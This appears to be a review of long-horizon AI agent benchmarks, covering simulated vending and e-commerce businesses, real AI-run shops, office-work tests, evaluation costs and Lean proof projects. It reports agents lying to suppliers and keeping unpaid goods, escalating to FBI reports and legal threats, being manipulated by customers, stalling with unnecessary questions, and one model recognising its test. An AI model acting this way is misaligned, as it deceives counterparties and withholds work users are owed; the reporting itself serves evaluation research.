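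Scoring the work as a whole also lowers the success rate. Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of Gaia2 Search tasks when they were run separately and 86.2% when they were run in sequence. Suppose a user needed 20 such tasks all done correctly, and every task was equally hard and independent of the others. Based on the separate score, the model would succeed 7% of the time, and based on the sequential score, 5%. In this example, requiring every task to be correct lowers the success rate far more than keeping the session open does. *DeliverBench* is less strict because it gives partial credit, but its clients also need all their files to be correct.

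How agents receive their instructions may also account for some of the difference. *No Reset* gives them one task at a time, while the pipeline gives them seven sets of instructions at once. GPT-5.5 completed twice as many chains in *ChainWorld* when it got the tasks one by one. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in *DeliverBench* also get one subtask at a time and still deliver weaker packages than you would expect from their earlier work.

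Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and they may lose less when their work depends on earlier results. The evidence from *DeliverBench* is mixed. Opus 5 produced the best final packages, but the gap between its subtask and package scores was 14.8 points, compared with 11.3 for the system with the smallest gap of the seven.

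## What do simulated businesses and other open-ended runs add?

Some benchmarks have an agent run a simulated business for months of simulated time and then count its money. Unlike the professional projects in *DeliverBench*, which end when the agent hands over its files, running a business has no natural end point. Stock may sell months after it was bought, or never, and rent is due whatever the owner does.

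### Runs with a goal and runs with an end date

In a goal-ended run, the agent stops when it has reached its goal, or thinks it has. A fixed-period run ends on a set date. Until then, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *AutoVend* (2026), costs accrue and conditions change whether or not the agent acts.

In a simulated business, an agent's early decisions affect what it can do later. An agent that misreads a receipt in OSWorld 2.0 may lose a checkpoint or two, but one that fills its storeroom with drinks nobody wants has less money for everything else it needs to buy that year. An agent that finds a cheap supplier in the first week has more to invest from then on.

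*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) criticises goal-ended benchmarks for judging only the finished product. It says they can't assess whether an agent tracks dependences across hundreds of subtasks, recovers from failures or uses its history to make better decisions. That is too sweeping, since SWE-Milestone tests dependence between pieces of work and SkillHorizon measures recovery from failed checks. The point about history is stronger, because few goal-ended tasks require the same kind of decision often enough for experience to help, whereas an agent running a simulated shop reorders stock all year.

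### A year with a vending machine

The best-known fixed-period benchmark is *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, which also has agents run real shops. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects cash. It also has tools for notes and reminders.

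Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and an agent that can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so an agent should sell off its stock before the last day.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. The table shows some of the leading results as of September 2026. The results for three models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which ran each model six times. The other results are averages of five runs.

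| Model | Average final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |

Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, so another five runs could easily reverse their order. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is more secure. That lead is about four times its standard error if the margins are standard deviations of single runs, but only 1.8 times if they are standard errors, which would leave some doubt.

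Andon Labs reports that the top models all find good prices and keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year.

### Breakdowns in the first version

Models in early 2025 could not reliably sustain a simulated business over a long run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went off course.

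The breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding. In Sonnet's worst run, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Instead of waiting, it declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had kept its money and threatened legal action with one second's notice. In another run, o3-mini wrote that it would use a tool instead of calling it, and continued this way for about 1,300 messages.

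The harness showed the models only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, but filling that memory doesn't seem to have triggered the breakdowns. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 10,000-token one.

### E-Commerce Bench

Fan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, published their benchmark in August 2026. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It can choose from 6,886 products and 576 suppliers, 152 of which are fraudulent.

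After the agent ships an order, the platform holds the payment for nine days and then moves it to a wallet, from which the agent must withdraw it. In one example, an agent pays for stock on the first day and gets its first cash back on day 16. The agent goes bankrupt after ten days in a row with a negative bank balance, even if there is money in its wallet.

In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, so the same email can get a different price in another run. A persuasive agent might talk a supplier into selling at a loss. In E-Commerce Bench, a fixed program makes every decision about price and acceptance, and a language model only puts those decisions into words, so two runs with identical actions end the year with the same amount of money.

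Besides final assets, Fan and colleagues measure six things:

- how well the agent bargains;
- how much of its spending goes to fraudulent suppliers;
- how far its assets fall from their peak;
- how much profit it makes per tool call;
- how many extra returns its pricing causes;
- whether it gets better prices on repeat orders.

The results cover 18 models, with five runs each, and the table shows seven of those models. The bargaining score is the share of the gap between the market price and the supplier's lowest acceptable price that the agent kept.

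| Model | Final assets, average | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs | Bargaining score | Spent on fraudulent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 0 | 0.67 | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 0 | 0.77 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥616,000 | 2 | 0.70 | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 0 | 0.66 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 0 | 0.71 | 6.1% |
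| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | ¥111,000 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | ¥11,000 | 4 | 0.63 | 20.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but it finished with less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's money, so skill in individual deals evidently isn't enough to make a business grow.

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two GPT-5.5 agents failed on day 17, before receiving any income. Across all runs, agents were overdrawn at the start of 177 days, and on 66 of those days a single withdrawal from the wallet would have covered the shortfall.

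### Do agents learn during the run?

The measure of repeat orders compares each price with the lowest the agent has already paid the same honest supplier for the same item. An agent that pays ¥120, then ¥110, then ¥100 never overpays by this measure. If it pays the same prices in the opposite order, it overpays by ¥10 and then by ¥20. Fan and colleagues divide the actual overpayment by the amount expected if the agent's prices had come in random order, so a ratio below 1 means that its prices tended to fall.

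Only two of the 18 models, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92), scored below 1. The median was 1.37, so most agents' prices got worse over the year. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview comes from the Alibaba team that designed the benchmark, so an independent check would be useful.

Forgetting could explain part of this. The harness deletes the oldest history when the context fills up, though agents can save up to 20 notes that it won't delete. They used the notes in only 2.1% of their tool calls. Fan and colleagues can't tell whether agents forgot the information or had it and reasoned badly about it.

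*AutoVend*, in which an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, includes a clear example of an agent repeating a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. It corrected the mistake by sending all three to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four requests and corrected them in the same way.

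Some goal-ended benchmarks test learning more directly. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in three environments where they must discover the rules by experiment. Runs average more than 60 tool calls in the standard version and more than 400 in the largest. People scored much higher than the agents, though newer models may do better. EdgeBench (Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 12 to 72 hours to learn from one environment, whereas most runs of the first Vending-Bench simulated months of business in 5 to 10 hours.

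### What the final balance measures

Running a shop for a year involves a lot of repetition. In E-Commerce Bench, 71.8% of tool calls were for shipping orders, moving to the next day, withdrawing money and putting stock on sale. Only 6% were for talking to suppliers and 0.66% for changing prices. A run therefore requires less new thinking than its number of steps would suggest. The same is true of a thousand maths problems, but in the shop each day's decisions depend on the stock and cash left over from the day before.

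Shi and colleagues wrote a simple program that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks every week and keeps price changes that raise profit. It turned ¥40,000 into ¥211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged ¥309,000 over three runs, but the other four models averaged between ¥92,000 and ¥148,000. Most of the models would have ended with more money if they had followed the program's rules for 180 days. So the benchmark tests consistency, which a single short task can't do, but a model can do well on it without sophisticated planning.

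The balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money. In one Vending-Bench 2 run, Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier, claiming it had paid another supplier about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Andon Labs found this by reading the agents' reasoning and emails, because a discount raises the score equally whether or not the agent got it honestly. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

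An average over a few runs can hide very different outcomes. GPT-5.5 averaged ¥702,000 in E-Commerce Bench over five runs, two of which went bankrupt early while the other three had good years. If the bankrupt runs ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.2 million, well above Claude Fable 5's average. Anyone choosing between the two models would want to know the risk of bankruptcy as well as the profits, and five runs give only a rough idea of that risk.

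More runs would help, but they are expensive. One simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in model usage fees, so five runs cost about $4,000. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, which would cost about $16,000 for one model.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In the first Vending-Bench, a language model made up each product's normal sales and how strongly customers react to its price. *AutoVend* has a firmer basis because Shi and colleagues built its customers from the sales records of 99 real machines. When they compared the simulation with eight weeks of sales they had not used to build it, total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure, but the weekly figures for individual machines were off by 47% on average, weighted by sales. Shi and colleagues themselves chose how customers react to price changes and did not check this against real data, which is a serious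 gap in a test where the agent sets the prices.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking Vending-Bench 2 and correctly remembered from the original paper how the simulated demand works. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Suspicion may have made it too cautious, or it may be worse at business than the models ranked above it.

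Agents running real shops have done badly so far. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office as a step from Vending-Bench to the physical world. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though its staff regularly intervened. Customers were part of the problem. One persuaded an agent to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message, and the agent then seemed to prioritize the scores over profit. An agent in the *Wall Street Journal*'s office spent some of its $1,000 on a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, Futurism reports. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters talked it into giving away all its stock.

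Forgetting causes trouble in real shops too. In April 2026, Andon Labs put a Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, where people made the coffee. Landymore reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) that a month later the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that the menu didn't use. An Andon Labs employee explained that the agent forgot past orders once they left its context window. Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that the agent running the company's San Francisco shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the rules it had written.

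By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the agent's running costs often matched or exceeded the day's sales, as Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). The vending simulations supply customers who will buy sensible products at sensible prices, whereas a real shop has to attract them. But a new café can lose money under any manager, and without a human-run café in the same place for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the loss is the agent's fault.

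Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* compares models on real businesses that the models invent. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money.

| | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
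| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything because it spent the least. Over a year, a business with no customers would fall behind one that was slowly gaining customers, but 77 hours is too short for early spending to pay off.

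## What long-horizon work do benchmarks still leave unmeasured?

An agent that runs a simulated shop is told from the start to make money, but an office worker often has to find out what needs doing, search through unsorted files, and deal with colleagues who want different things. Several benchmarks from 2026 test one or two of these difficulties, usually within a single day.

### Finding out what needs doing

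*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months at a company. In each test, the agent sees one employee's emails, chats, calendar and files on a particular day and lists the tasks the employee still has to do. It then carries out each correctly identified task in a fresh session, and a program checks what has changed in the mailboxes, documents and business records. The end-to-end score is the average over all 120 tasks, counting any task the agent did not identify as zero.

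The 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70, and they lost marks at different stages. The table shows four of them.

| | Tasks found | Score on tasks found | End-to-end score | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 127 |

Haiku 4.5 missed half the tasks, which accounted for 65% of its lost marks. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly all of them, but in 41% of the tasks it attempted, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked. Asking is sometimes appropriate at work, but at least some of these questions were unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask every time it had to summarise a risk ledger, while Opus 5.5 got full marks on all nine of its attempts at the same tasks.

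Sixty percent of the models' false alarms were requests that someone had already answered. False alarms don't lower the end-to-end score, because the harness carries out only the tasks that match real ones. In a real office, Grok 4.7 might have started its 74 mistaken jobs too.

Each test day begins with an empty task list, so the agent never has to remember what it did the day before. Tasks due on the same day share a workspace, and the agent's work on one can change a record that another depends on. If the agent then fails the second task, Chen and colleagues leave it out of the score. They excluded up to seven tasks per run for this reason. This makes the scores fairer but removes some of the interference that makes connected work hard.

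### Working in surroundings not built for the task

Benchmark designers often give an agent files chosen to suit the task. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much easier this makes the work. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's anonymised records, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events that had happened there. For each task, each expert also picked the files they thought the agent would need. They typically picked about nine, while some of the employees whose jobs the agents took over could see 775.

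Three agents did 192 runs, half with files an expert had selected and half with every file the employee could see. They met 76.7% of the criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all the files. The difference came from searching. Agents read the necessary evidence 90.4% of the time with the selected files and 72.8% of the time with all of them. When they did read it, they performed about equally well in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%).

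With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. On one task, agents did 13 points *better* with the full set of files. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's also changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents.

*WorkWorlds* doesn't test long work, since runs with the full set of files averaged only 30 to 38 tool calls. But its result suggests that longer benchmarks with hand-picked files may overstate how well agents would do in a real office.

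### Requests that change during a session

SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent a complete description of one code change. Real sessions are more varied. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in JetBrains programming tools. About half the sessions had a single message, a third had at least three, and roughly a tenth had eight or more.

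In the sessions with three or more messages, bug fixes and new features made up less than half of the requests, compared with 94% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. The engineers also asked questions, planned changes, requested reviews and told the agent to run things, often switching between these within a session. A language model assigned the labels. On a sample of 100 sessions, three different models agreed 76% of the time on average.

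Slinko and colleagues then built SWE-TaskFlow, which makes existing benchmark tasks more like these sessions. It splits each description into three messages and can add questions about the code, but keeps the original project and final tests. They score a benchmark's resemblance to the real sessions as

$$\text{TFAS} = 100\,(S_L\, S_T\, S_R)^{1/3}$$

The three $S$ values, each between 0 and 1, compare the length of sessions, the types of request and the order of those types. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks score 0 because each has only one message, while every target session has at least three. Splitting them raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions raises it to 77.8.

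In a pilot on 700 tasks, splitting each task's description roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs. Each version was run only three times, without significance tests, so splitting could still have a small effect on success. The increase in cost is clearer, but a leaderboard that reports only success would not show it.

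The requests in this pilot arrive gradually, but the user never changes their mind, because the splitting rules forbid adding or dropping any requirement. The messages are also fixed in advance, whatever the agent does. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) has 75 tasks in which a simulated developer can inspect the agent's work and respond to it. This is more realistic, but two agents may receive different messages, which makes their scores harder to compare.

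Users also interrupt one task with another. *Switch-SWE* (2026) gives an agent the requests for one task either in a row or mixed with requests for four other unfinished tasks. The five tasks share one conversation, but each has its own copy of the code, so the comparison isolates the effect of switching.

### Coordinating with other people

In most benchmarks, the agent has no other people to consult or risk offending. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one of 60 occupations for a simulated workday. Language models play the agent's colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The tasks are technically easy, but it is hard for the agent to know what it may decide, promise or share.

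In one of the 100 tasks, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent must not offer the affected advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed. GPT-6.2 Astra got this right in one run out of three. In the other two, it made the offer too early, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after sending the email.

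The best model overall, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 61.3% of the checks that required discretion or fairness. Extra reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%.

When 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent outscored them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. Many employees may therefore not pass every check either. The agents' scores are also low partly because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed.

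The simulation ends after one day, so an advertiser who received a premature offer can complain that afternoon but can't take its business elsewhere the next month.

### Work lasting weeks, and results that come later

No well-known benchmark seems to give an agent one job for weeks of real time. Simulated businesses cover up to a year, but the agent can skip to the next day as soon as it finishes its work. Some of the longest real-time tests, EdgeBench and *Make Me a Million-Bench*, last about three days. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) cites ClawMark, which tests coworker agents on "multi-day" work. Andon Labs' café has run for months, but it is a single business.

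Real time matters because much of a long job is waiting. A supplier may take a week to reply, or a manager may approve only half of a plan. Xu and colleagues point out that the agent must keep its records through such gaps and, after each event, work out which of its responsibilities are still open.

There also seems to be no established benchmark that checks months later whether an agent's own decisions were good. *FutureSim* (2026) comes close by replaying past world events with known outcomes, but it can't show the consequences of the agent's actions, because the recorded events happen whatever the agent does. Software benchmarks shorten the wait by having the agent make the next change immediately, which exposes some bad design decisions. There is no such shortcut for testing decisions about whom to hire or which research to fund, and METR found that models are weaker at judgements that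 no program can check.

### Why the gaps persist

Comparing agents with human experts is slow and expensive. If each of SWE-Marathon's 20 projects takes an expert 40 to 400 hours, one human attempt at each would take 800 to 8,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $80,000 to $800,000, not counting repeat attempts.

Graders also need a result they can check. *SWE-Together* (2026) drew 109 tasks from 11,260 real coding sessions, a yield of less than 1%. The researchers had to discard every session they couldn't reproduce and verify, so the remaining tasks are probably tidier than the original work. Slinko and colleagues face the same problem with planning and code review, which engineers often ask for but no one yet knows how to grade automatically.

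Because long tasks are hard to make, there are few of them, and scores are imprecise. If an agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent solves 30% of tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 20 percentage points with 20 tasks and 4 points with 500. Repeating each task reduces the error caused by luck in individual runs, but 20 projects are still a small sample of all the projects people might want done.

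Live environments add another difficulty, because two agents that use the same website a month apart may face different tasks. Models also change quickly. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so a three-month trial of K2.6 begun at its release would have ended after K3 was available.

### What one long suite costs

Most of the tokens in a long run are resent history, and many providers keep recent input in a cache and charge less for it. The cost of running a suite once is therefore

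$$C = NT\big[w\,p_{\text{out}} + (1-w)\big(c\,p_{\text{cache}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{in}}\big)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $T$ is the number of tokens per run in millions, $w$ is the share of tokens that the model writes, and $c$ is the share of input that comes from the cache. The three $p$ values are prices per million tokens.

SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, and runs average 27.2 million tokens, about 0.5% of which are written by the model. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's prices per million tokens as $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. At those prices, running the suite once costs about $2,800 without caching, or about $470 if 95% of the input comes from the cache. Five runs would cost between $2,400 and $14,000. The token count is an average over several models and harnesses, so a particular agent could cost much more or less.

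Published costs also vary widely. Li and colleagues estimate that one run of the 77 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 costs $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, before caching discounts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 for running one agent on eight shorter benchmarks. High costs discourage repeated runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), for example, runs each model only once, following the original OSWorld, where a run could cost thousands of dollars.

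A run's cost rises faster than its length. If the history grows steadily, the first, second and third hours should account for 11%, 33% and 56% of the three-hour total. Li and colleagues' actual figures were 18%, 31% and 51%. Compacting the history eventually limits this growth.

Most of the money spent on evaluation goes to failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost an average of $664 for each task it didn't solve and $101 for each task it did. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by stopping a run once its outcome looks predictable, but on long tasks this could cut off agents that would have recovered.

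For most models, running a long suite costs much less than paying experts to do the same work. Model fees help explain why researchers rarely repeat runs, but the cost of creating and checking long tasks is probably the bigger obstacle.

### Proofs that took weeks

Agents have already finished very long projects outside benchmarks. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using the proof language Lean. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

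In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

Proofs like these contain long chains of dependent steps. Researchers in China have formalized four theorems that form part of the same classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the longest chain in the network of statements leading to one of them has 458 levels. The longest run lasted more than nine days, and the system compacted its history hundreds of times. An agent that got each level right 99% of the time and couldn't catch its errors would get the whole chain right about 1% of the time.

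Agents can therefore keep and build on their own results for days, and low benchmark scores don't show that they are incapable of long tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. But these projects had several advantages that much other work lacks.

Lean itself matters most because it rejects incorrect proofs, so the agent can try again and no other agent builds on the mistake. Lean can't check whether an unproved statement is true or worth proving, so Claude agents usually checked each other's statements before starting on a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says this caught several false statements early. An agent planning a year's marketing has nothing like Lean to check each decision.

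The Fermat agents also relied on a shared record of the project. In their first attempts, they "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me mapped which theorems depended on which, and the agents used the map to choose what to prove next. The early failures resemble those in benchmarks where agents lose track of their work, and the later success shows how much a harness can help.

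The Fermat project needed less human direction than Axiom's. In the Fermat project, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, while Axiom's staff directed the agents throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton et al.) lists 31 contributors and includes the initial blueprint given to the agents. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had a fixed goal and a known route to most of it, although Axiom had to find a way around a flaw in one published argument.

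The work was less sequential than the number of days suggests, because dozens of agents could prove separate theorems at the same time. It is also unclear how easily others can build on the results. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a grant to formalize the same theorem, told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough to build on. But Anthropic says that most of the Fermat code is not yet in a form that could go into Lean's main mathematical library.

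Companies are also more likely to announce a finished proof than an abandoned one, so these successes don't give a success rate. Measuring one would be expensive. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $150,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's listed price of $25 per million. Twenty projects of that size would cost about $3 million in output alone.
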